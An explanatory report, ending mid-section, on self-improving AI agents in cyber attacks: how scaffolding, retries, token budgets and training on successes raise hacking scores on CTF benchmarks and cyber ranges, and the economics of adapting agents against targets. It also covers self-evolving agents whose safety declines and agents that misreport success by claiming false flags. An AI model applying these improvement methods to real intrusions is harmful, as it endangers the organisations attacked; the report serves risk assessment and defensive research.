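# Self-improving AI agents in malicious cyber attacks: what dynamic risk research shows and where it stops

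## What a self-improving attack agent is

A self-improving attack agent is software that uses a language model to attack computer systems and gets better at it by drawing on its earlier attempts. Either the operator or the agent itself may make the improvements. Most research that tries to measure this dates from 2025 and 2026. It combines security researchers' tests of how well language models solve hacking exercises with AI researchers' work on agents that learn from experience on ordinary jobs such as programming.

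### Models, agents and scaffolding

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes text in and produces text out. By itself, it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. A programmer makes an agent by connecting the model to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. The loop runs until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

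Researchers call the software around the model scaffolding. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to include the agent's tools and how it explores, plans and splits a task into pieces. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably, while Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from. The difference matters little for attack agents, since an attacker who runs the software can change all of it.

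More importantly, the same model can perform very differently in different scaffolding. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the scaffolding together. So an attacker who can't build a better model may still be able to improve the agent by changing its scaffolding.

Many security agents do defensive work, such as finding and repairing bugs. Of the systems covered in the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 54% use a single agent and 46% use several that divide the work. In 88% of the systems, the language model both plans the steps and takes them. PentestGPT is built for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). Its scaffolding has one module that keeps a high-level tree of tasks and another that turns each goal into concrete commands, so that details don't overwhelm the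 planning.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Most tests of these agents use capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a program, website or file that they have deliberately made vulnerable. Competitors submit the flag to show that they found a way in. Human hackers have competed like this since at least 1996, when the DEF CON conference held the first widely known contest. In the most common format, the challenges are stand-alone puzzles in subjects such as cryptography, digital forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

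Like a human player, an agent gets a description of the task and usually some starter files. One widely used collection, InterCode CTF, takes its 100 tasks from a competition for high school students. Researchers like the format because scoring needs no judgement, only a check that the string matches. A signal that reliably shows the agent or its operator whether an attempt succeeded is called a verifier, and an agent needs something like it to learn from its attempts. A CTF puzzle is still an exercise, and in the stand-alone format no defender watches for the intrusion or responds to it.

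### Four parts that can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a compact definition of a self-evolving agent. It builds on the formalisation by Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. They write the agent as a bundle of four changeable parts:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

M is the language model, mem the memory, T the set of tools and W the workflow, meaning the order and arrangement of steps. When the agent works on a task it produces a trajectory τ, the full record of the situations it met and the actions it took. Afterwards it receives feedback r, which may come from the environment (the program crashed, the flag was right) or from a critique that the agent writes of its own work. An evolution function f then produces the next version of the agent:

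θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

In words, the agent that attempts the next task is the current agent, revised based on its last attempt and the outcome. The function takes only the latest attempt as input, so earlier attempts matter only through the changes they have already made to θ.

The designer of such an agent looks for an f that maximizes total performance over a run of tasks, but nothing in the formula guarantees that a given update helps. As late as October 2026, *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) treated it as unknown whether such updates add up to lasting gains or interfere with one another.

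Each part changes in a different way, and Shao and colleagues tested examples of all four. In Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between writing coding problems and solving them, and training on the results changes the model itself. SE-Agent leaves the model unchanged and stores strategies drawn from past programming attempts in its memory. Agents modelled on a system called Alita write a small program for one task and keep it as a tool for later ones. AFlow tries alternative workflows and uses the results to decide which to try next.

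As a harmless example of the loop, suppose a coding agent has to write a script that fetches last month's orders from an online service. It puts the date in the wrong format, so the service rejects the request and the task fails. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a design in which a second component then reads the record of the attempt, identifies the wrong date format as the cause and stores a short "Lesson" in long-term memory. When the agent gets a similar task some weeks later, a similarity search finds the lesson, the scaffolding gives it to the model along with the new task, and the agent writes the date correctly.

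Here τ is the record of the failed script, r is the rejection, and f is the step that writes the lesson. Only mem has changed. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same. After the same failure, the agent could instead have kept a small date-conversion program (a tool) or added a step that checks the service's documentation before each request (workflow), or its developer could have trained the model on the corrected script. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* ranks forms of self-improvement by how permanent they are and how much computing they need, and the written lesson ranks lowest on both. It's also easy to undo, since deleting the note leaves the agent liable to make the old mistake again.

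### Mutation, adjustment, repetition and self-evolution

An attack program can look more capable on its second day than on its first without having learned anything in this sense. People tend to use the term "self-improving" for four different things.

| | What changes | What prompts the change | What is left for the next task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutation | The program's own code | A need to look unfamiliar to antivirus software | Different code with the same skill |
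| Adjustment | The plan within one session | Results so far in that session | Nothing |
| Repetition | Only the number of attempts | The operator's willingness to pay for more | Nothing |
| Self-evolution | Model, memory, tools or workflow | Feedback from an earlier attempt | The change itself |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a piece of experimental malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. Google's analysts inferred that its author wanted a "metamorphic script that can evolve over time", and the press picked up the word "evolve", as in SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025). Only the program's appearance evolves, though. In Google's account, the rewriting runs on a schedule (hourly, in one version),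 and no result from one version shapes the next. Google also judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device.

Nearly every agent adjusts its actions within a session, which is the purpose of the agent loop. When a command fails, the model reads the error message and issues a different command. This kind of replanning is the dominant planning style among the agents covered in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*. One of them, the penetration-testing agent AutoPentester, uses earlier test results in its later decisions so that it does not keep starting over from the description of the target. This is learning within the session, but if nothing is saved afterward, the agent starts its next task with nothing learned from this one.

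Repetition involves no learning, so later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers call this figure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and Anthropic compares raising k to taking more "shots on goal".

Wei and colleagues' procedure for an attack agent separates adjustment from repetition. An inner loop allows up to N rounds of action and response, with the agent's memory growing each round. An outer loop allows up to k attempts, each starting with an empty memory.

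Whether the improvement comes from extra attempts or a lasting change to the agent affects the attack's cost and reach, although a rise from 10% to 65% is a large change for the victim either way. The operator has to pay for extra attempts on every new target, and the target has to allow them. A lasting change has to be paid for only once and may then help against many targets. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish computing used while an agent works on its target, which mostly helps with that one task, from computing used on the agent beforehand, which tends to produce skills that transfer.

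Only self-evolution, where the agent is better at the next task because of the last, fits the term in its strict sense. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, spell that sense out as three conditions that must all hold:

- Some feedback signal steers the changes towards better performance.
- The changes outlast the session.
- The agent itself determines when to change and what to change, without a human approving every step.

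The conditions exclude some systems that might seem to qualify. An agent that saves every conversation unsorted fails the first condition because nothing directs the accumulation. PROMPTFLUX, as Google describes it, also fails the first. Adjustment within a session fails the second, and a model that humans tune with their own ratings fails the third. Repetition does not change the agent, so the conditions do not apply.

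Many authors use the term more loosely. Gao and colleagues count adaptation during a task as self-evolution and call it "intra-test-time". This fits poorly with their own definition, which requires a persistent effect, because one of the methods they list under that heading temporarily updates the model for a single hard problem and then resets the weights. They consider full autonomy still an aspiration, so they also include early forms, which they call "proto-evolution". Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, likewise group repeated self-critique on a single task with lasting updates to memory. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) acknowledges that "self-evolution" has referred to many different concepts. It is therefore worth checking whether a system with that label keeps any changes after the task ends.

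### Where the name comes from

Wei and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, wrote about "self-improvement" and about adversaries who improve an agent step by step. It was Shao and colleagues who later described this work as a study of self-evolving agents. Their review of related work says the Princeton-led study explored the risks of such agents but concentrated on "their malicious use in cyber attacks". They distinguish this from their own subject, "unforeseen risks", meaning harm that arises from self-evolution without anyone intending it. The description is unlikely to be a misreading, because Boyi Wei, joint first author of the Princeton-led study, is also an author of the later paper. Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker with a small computing budget could raise an agent's hacking score, which rose by more than 40% relative to the starting level on one set of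 CTF tasks. Shao and colleagues measured how self-improvement affected an agent's safety, which mostly declined.

The Princeton-led work seems to meet the strict definition in part. Of the five ways it covers of improving an agent, two leave a lasting change shaped by feedback: training the model on its own successful attempts, and having the model revise its own workflow. A person still has to start both procedures, but this does not appear to break the third condition of Lin and colleagues. They allow human designers to set the outer limits, and they count AFlow as self-evolving even though a person has to launch it too.

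Two of the other three ways, more attempts and more rounds per attempt, are just repetition and adjustment. The third is a borderline case. After a failed attempt, the model rewrites its own instructions before trying the same task again, which carries a lesson into the next attempt but is meant to help with the current task rather than later ones. Much of what the study measured is therefore improvement of an attack agent without self-evolution in the strict sense.

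## How fixed tests measure hacking ability, and what a larger budget changes

Testers usually evaluate an attack agent with a static evaluation. They pick a set of tasks and one agent configuration, meaning a model with its tools, instructions and memory. They limit the number of attempts per task and steps per attempt, and report the share of tasks the agent solves. In a dynamic evaluation, the testers also try to improve the agent and measure how far its score rises within a stated budget.

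Static tests are popular because they are fairly cheap and repeatable, and they give comparable scores to models tested under the same conditions. But the scores also depend on the test's limits. An agent that runs out of steps just before reaching the flag scores zero, the same as one that couldn't work out how to start.

### Three benchmarks and how long they lasted

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that many research groups share. The Princeton-led team used three CTF benchmarks drawn from different levels of competition. InterCode CTF, from 2023, contains the high-school tasks already mentioned. Wei and colleagues dropped ten of its 100 tasks as unsolvable, so no agent could have scored above 90% on the full set. NYU CTF, from 2024, has a test set of 200 challenges from New York University's annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week. Cybench, also from 2024, has 40 challenges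 from four competitions and includes professional-level material.

Cybench was a useful test of the strongest models for less than two years. In April 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners, on 35 Cybench challenges. The model solved every challenge in all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models. Anthropic put more weight on tests built from real software, such as CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks. Each task gives the agent a general description of a known flaw, which the agent must reproduce. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym.

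By September CyberGym was no longer a useful test either, and Anthropic dropped it from the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.1. That card includes ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws that the agent has to turn into working exploits, and gives results for two-hour and six-hour limits. Scores on this test are still well below the maximum. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 42.4% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 30.3%.

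GPT-5 has also done well in competitions against people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered it in elite CTF events, and in one of the hardest of that year it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. The success rate of OpenAI's models on the company's own CTF tests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

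Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the model may have refused to attack. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs before using a single tool. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and scored 9.4%. When they ran Sol again after OpenAI had verified their account, it scored 87.2%. They don't attribute the whole increase to verification, since other things may have changed between the two dates, but the 9.4% was plainly a poor measure of Sol's skill.

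A cyber range is a harder test than a CTF puzzle: a simulated network in which the agent has to get from one machine to another. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, builds such ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest one so far, which has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and no route planted by the designers. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

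AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The strongest models still have weak spots. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular gave the model challenges that each tested a single skill. Astra averaged 100% in network attack simulation and vulnerability research, but only 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had no success against fully hardened targets.

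### Counting attempts with pass@k

Most of these scores are averages over several runs of each task, and pass@k is the standard way to turn those runs into a statement about k attempts. Wei and colleagues use a formula that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for models that write code. If the testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

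where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all tasks.

Suppose an agent tries one task 12 times and succeeds 3 times. Nine of the 12 runs are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. For five attempts, there are C(9, 5) = 126 ways to pick five failures and C(12, 5) = 792 ways to pick any five runs, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. Pass@10 is 1 because there are only nine failures, so any ten runs must include a success.

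The shortcut from the earlier one-in-ten example treats the observed rate as the true one. Here it gives 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, the shortcut's result is too low, while the formula's is correct. The difference is large enough to matter with only 12 runs.

Neither calculation helps with a task that the agent never solves during the test. If c is 0, the formula gives 0 for every k, but the agent may still be able to solve the task on rare occasions. An agent that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts has a 78% chance of failing 12 times in a row, yet an attacker who ran it 200 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

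Averaging over tasks also hides how much an agent gains from more attempts. Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 0.25 and differ widely with five attempts. If one solves every task a quarter of the time, it reaches 0.76, while an agent that always solves the same quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 0.25 however often it tries.

Real models fall between these two. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Most of its failures must therefore have come from tasks it could hardly ever solve. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it solved nearly all the tasks it had missed at first when given more attempts.

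### What earlier testers varied

The number of attempts a tester allows can greatly change the headline score. An agent that solves each task one time in ten has a 27% chance of solving a given task at least once in 3 attempts (pass@3), 72% in 12 attempts and 96% in 30. The Cybench paper used 3 attempts, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini used 12, and Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30.

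Wei and colleagues compared these three with four other evaluations: the papers that introduced InterCode and NYU CTF, a joint UK and US government report on OpenAI's o1 model, and the paper on EnIGMA, an agent with interactive debugging tools.

| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Rounds per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InterCode | not varied | 1 to 10 |
| NYU CTF | up to 5 | not varied |
| Cybench | up to 3 | not varied |
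| EnIGMA | not varied | not varied |
| o1 government report | up to 10 | 1 to 100 |
| o3 and o4-mini system card | up to 12 | not varied |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | up to 30 | not varied |

Only the o1 report varied both. None of the seven let the agent rewrite its instructions after a failure, train on its own successes or redesign its workflow. The Princeton-led team later tested these three other kinds of change.

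Developers had often improved the agents in these evaluations before testing them. EnIGMA's whole contribution was better scaffolding, which its human designers built before the test began. Kassianik and colleagues note that Turtayev and colleagues had shown in 2024 that changes in prompting, tools and number of attempts could substantially change the score on InterCode CTF. But nearly all the evaluations reported only how good the finished agent was, and did not measure how much better it could get with further work or what that work would cost.

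The comparison ends in early 2025. Since then testers have done much more on the question of budget, and rather less on the rest.

### What more tokens buy

The newer studies mostly set budgets in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The count normally includes what the model reads, and an agent rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. A long attempt can therefore use tens of millions of tokens, even though the agent writes far fewer.

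In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published a joint test of what happens when AI agents can use more tokens or turns. Each tested models from November 2025 or earlier on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a compaction tool to its agents' scaffolding to fit more of their history into that space.

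Older models tended to stall because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, and a larger budget mostly led to more of the same failures. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

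AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This helps attackers with small budgets, since going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million. It also makes the ceiling harder for testers to find, because each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

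A single run is still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid around $10 per run on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. Testing gets expensive because it requires many tasks and several runs of each. At AISI's average price, running a suite of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,600 per model.

Irregular proposes a different measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It is high for very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker has reason to care more about the lowest cost per success than about the highest achievable score.

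AISI says it can't cleanly separate the effect of the scaffolding from that of the model, and that its samples are large enough to show the trend but too small to determine exact success rates. To illustrate what a small budget could hide, it also describes a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, but it did not measure this.

### Is there a plateau?

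If scores level off at some budget, a tester can stop there and report the ceiling. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a point on seven benchmarks. Two of these test hacking, and for both they reused AISI's results. One is a set of 71 CTF tasks. AISI had run ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on each task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The scaffolding reported success or failure to the agent, but not partial progress.

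All ten models were still improving at the limit. What counts as improving depends on a rate that McFadyen and colleagues define as

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in percentage points and B the largest budget. It estimates how many points a tenfold increase in budget would add if the gain from the last doubling carried on at the same pace. They treat a curve as flat if g is below 1.

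This is a low bar. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so a model passes if its score rises by 0.3 points over the final doubling. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes in 355 runs are enough. That all ten models were still improving therefore shows that none had reached a firm ceiling, but it does not by itself show that they had much left to gain.

Other results in the same study give a better idea of how much a larger budget helps, though none of them involve hacking. A much larger budget than usual added about 12 points each on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. It added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that people already run with large budgets, and 0.3 on a set of hard medical questions, even though the usual budget there is tiny. More computing seems to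 help where the agent can search, check its work and try again, and a CTF task allows all three.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at why newer models do better. On the CTF tasks, newer models solved problems that older models never solved, succeeded more consistently on problems they could solve, and used fewer tokens per success. The first two improvements were largest on the harder tasks. A test with a small budget can miss some of this improvement because hard tasks tend to take longer.

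AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measured that effect using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Progress over the past year also looked faster at the higher limit, where the trend was about 60% steeper.

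The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation. In May 2026 AISI said the longest task in its suite was 12 hours, and if that had not changed, the estimate comes from extending a fitted curve past the last data point. AISI also reported that month that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. For those models, the tasks were too short to show what a larger budget does.

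### Longer attacks

Cyber ranges take longer to complete. The Last Ones, a range that AISI's Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. None of the models it tested finished with less than 30 million tokens.

The agent gets credit for partial progress, so the scores are informative even when no run reaches the end of the attack. In April 2026 AISI reported tests with limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens. Most models had 10 or 15 runs at the lower limit and five at the higher one. They kept advancing through the attack as the token budget grew.

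In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to get further however many tokens it used, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model is too weak to benefit from more tokens or that it has few steps left to complete, and only the height of the curve distinguishes these cases.

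A better model can also succeed where a larger budget does not. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Testers can also split the same number of tokens among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. At the largest budgets, ten short attempts did better on average in all five non-hacking benchmarks. The gap was 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 3 to 6 on the mathematics and programming tests, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes. Some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. The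 researchers did not run this comparison on the hacking tasks, though these resemble the programming tests more than exam questions.

### Spending on attack and on defence

If extra spending helped attackers and defenders equally, larger budgets might matter less for security overall. Kassianik and colleagues directly compared the effect of extra spending on attack and defence. They tested attack on 39 Cybench challenges, running each three times, and defence on Boss of the SOC version 1 (BOTS), a public exercise in investigating a past intrusion. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems. In BOTS, the agent searches security logs to answer 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total.

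Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per task. To see what a smaller budget would have done, the researchers recounted every completed run that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The comparison is fair because the agents had no information about their cost limits and so could not have planned around them.

| Model | Cybench: $0.80 to full budget | BOTS: $0.80 to full budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% (+18.8) | 91.3% to 93.9% (+2.6) |
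| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% (+10.3) | 73.0% to 73.0% (0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% (+2.6) | 74.1% to 81.0% (+6.9) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% to 43.9% (0) | 73.8% to 77.8% (+4.0) |

DeepSeek v4 Pro's gain of zero on Cybench is uninformative because its limit there was already $0.75. The other three models gained an average of 10.6 points on the attack tasks and 3.2 on the defensive ones. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work does not scale with budget the way CTF tasks do. They say extra money on Cybench pays for more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start, while on BOTS it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important clue.

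GPT-5.5 is an exception, because it gained more on defence than on attack. A simpler explanation could cover both it and Claude Opus 4.8, which is that a model has little room to improve on a test where its score is already high. Each scored above 91% on one test at a budget of $0.80 and gained only 2.6 points there with a larger budget. Each gained more on the test where it started lower.

DeepSeek v4 Flash is the best evidence for a real difference between attack and defence. It started at about the same level on both, with 76% on attack and 73% on defence, but gained 10 points on attack and none on defence. In a separate run with the defensive limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, it scored 73.9%, compared with 73.0% at the lower limit. The uncertainty range for that difference is a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. On Cybench, the same model kept solving new challenges after more than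 800 tool calls.

Only one of the three cases is clear, which is weak support for a general rule. BOTS also may not be a good test of investigation, because the exercise dates from 2017 and its answers are public. GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% from the text of the questions alone, without tools or logs. Points that a model can get from memory do not depend on how long it searches, so they would flatten the budget curve whether or not defensive work itself benefits from more searching. The Cybench result is firmer, at least for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, which solved a sizeable number of additional tasks for a little over a dollar more per task.

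### From a larger budget to a changed agent

In all these budget studies, the testers raised the token budget without changing the agent's model, tools or general instructions. If the agent solved a task after 40 million tokens, it could already do that task, given enough time. Compaction is the closest thing to an exception, because it changes the scaffolding. Without it, a long run would have hit the limit on how much text the model can take in, so part of the apparent effect of a larger budget may come from better memory management.

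The difference from dynamic evaluation is easy to state in symbols. Let θ₀ be the agent as the testers received it, and let s(θ, b) be the score of an agent θ that may spend b on its target. A static evaluation gives s(θ₀, b) for one value of b, and a budget study gives it for many. In a dynamic evaluation with a total budget B, the testers look for the highest value of

s(θ′, b), where a + b ≤ B

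Here θ′ is any agent that an operator can make out of θ₀, and a is the cost of making it. Most of a is adaptation-time compute, spent before the attack, and b is deployment-time compute, spent during it. The operator can also leave the agent unchanged (a = 0), so the best dynamic score can't be lower than the best static score on the same budget. A budget curve doesn't show whether it is much higher or hardly higher at all.

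GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's Zero Energy range every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. OpenAI closed that gap by releasing a new model. A dynamic evaluation would measure how much of the gap an attacker could close with Sol by spending a fixed sum of money on changes to the agent's instructions, memory, tools or workflow.

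## Why computer attacks may suit automated improvement, and when they do not

There is some reason to expect that an attacker could close part of such a gap. Wei and colleagues consider hacking "uniquely suited" to improving an agent step by step, and their argument rests on three premises:

1. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked.
2. Successful attacks can bring in enough money to justify a large computing bill.
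3. An attacker can reset or copy some targets, and so try again from the same starting point.

Dynamic risk researchers conclude that an attacker can improve an agent by trial and error, and that a risk assessment should account for the improvements an attacker could make within their budget.

Hacking gives clear signals of success, unlike writing a persuasive speech, where no automatic check can tell a good result from a bad one. An agent that breaks a cipher can read the message, and one that breaks into a database sees records it couldn't see before. As Wei writes in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a summary for general readers, "you either breached the system or you didn't." As an example of the financial incentive, the Princeton-led team cites ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), which brings criminals over a billion dollars a year. Honest researchers have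 a similar incentive because companies pay outsiders who report flaws.

### Resettable and stateful targets

A resettable environment is a target that the attacker can return to its starting state or has many identical copies of. Examples include a program the attacker has downloaded and a stolen file of scrambled passwords, which the attacker can test guesses against offline for as long as they can pay for the computing. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several failures, or a website may block an address that has sent it a suspicious query.

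For stateful environments, Wei and colleagues set the number of attempts to one. This rules out retrying after a failure, whether with the same instructions or rewritten ones. The agent can still adjust its plan during the attempt, but it can't undo a bad step. The attacker therefore has to improve the agent beforehand, on something other than the target.

An attacker may get more than one try. A login page that locks after five wrong passwords allows four wrong guesses without locking. Some defences also fail to recognise a returning attacker. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy system that keeps a record for each visitor, so an attacker who changed identity would be treated as a new one. An attacker with no particular target can also try many companies once each. With a 2% chance of success against each of 1,000 similar companies, the expected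 number of break-ins is 20.

A defended target can also change during the first attempt. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an attack agent against the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender that could repair weaknesses and respond to the intrusion. On two of the networks, the best defensive arrangement cut the share of flags captured from 100% to zero. On a simulated company network, the defender only slowed the attacker and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. When a smaller model defended that network, it locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Several of the researchers work for a security company and so have a commercial interest in AI defenders, but they published this failure.

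Having only one try matters less as agents become more reliable. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) unmonitored Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, so a second try would have added little there. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, warned that the institute's ranges at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that succeeds every time under those conditions could still be caught on its first attempt against a company that monitors its network.

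### Two kinds of computing and no outside help

Wei and colleagues consider five ways of improving an agent, which differ in whether the attacker uses the computing power during the attack (deployment-time) or beforehand (adaptation-time).

| Way of improving the agent | Kind of computing | Possible against a stateful target? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More attempts | Deployment-time | No |
| More rounds per attempt | Deployment-time | Yes, but the agent can't undo mistakes |
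| Rewriting instructions after a failure | Deployment-time | No |
| Training on its own successes | Adaptation-time | Yes, with practice tasks |
| Redesigning the workflow | Adaptation-time | Yes, with practice tasks |

Suppose the adaptation has a one-off cost of a and raises the chance of success against each target by Δp, a successful attack is worth V, and the attacker goes after n similar targets. Ignoring everything else, the adaptation pays if

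n × Δp × V > a

The computing in the Princeton-led experiment cost roughly $36. At that price, raising the chance of breaking into a single target by one percentage point is profitable if a break-in is worth more than $3,600. With 100 targets, the threshold falls to $36. The premise about money therefore doesn't really depend on ransomware totals, which combine the income of all ransomware criminals and give little information about a single attack. The formula leaves out the work of turning access into money and the risk of arrest, which may well matter more to a criminal than the computing bill.

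*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the deployment-time compute budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on two of AISI's ranges. The larger budget costs more, but the paper reports that using it required no particular technical skill.

Wei and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a fixed computing budget and can change both the model and the scaffolding, but gets no outside help. The attacker cannot use a stronger model, hints from a person or any information beyond the feedback the agent gets from its environment. They dropped a step from the training method they borrowed because it gives the model hints about tasks it has failed.

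This rule exists because, if a stronger model supplied the missing idea, the test would no longer show how much risk came from the model under assessment. That could matter in court, because whoever sues a developer has to show that the developer's model contributed to the harm. But the rule also makes the study's attacker worse equipped in one respect than most real ones.

### Knowing that an attempt worked

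Wei and colleagues first write that success is "usually clear", but when they discuss repeated attempts, they make the stronger claim that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". That claim is true of the CTF tasks they used, but not of hacking in general. An intruder who has obtained a password may not know whether the account gives access to anything valuable, or whether a defender has noticed. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) makes a similar point about penetration testing, where agents have to pick out the valid findings among many leads that go nowhere.

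Agents misjudge their success even in CTF tasks. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on the same challenges. More than 15 researchers then spent four months reading over 1,500 records of the runs. Several systems had "hallucinated" flags, meaning they mistook other text for the flag and stopped. The paper's introduction lists eight of the 13 systems as affected, but its detailed count lists 28 cases in six systems.

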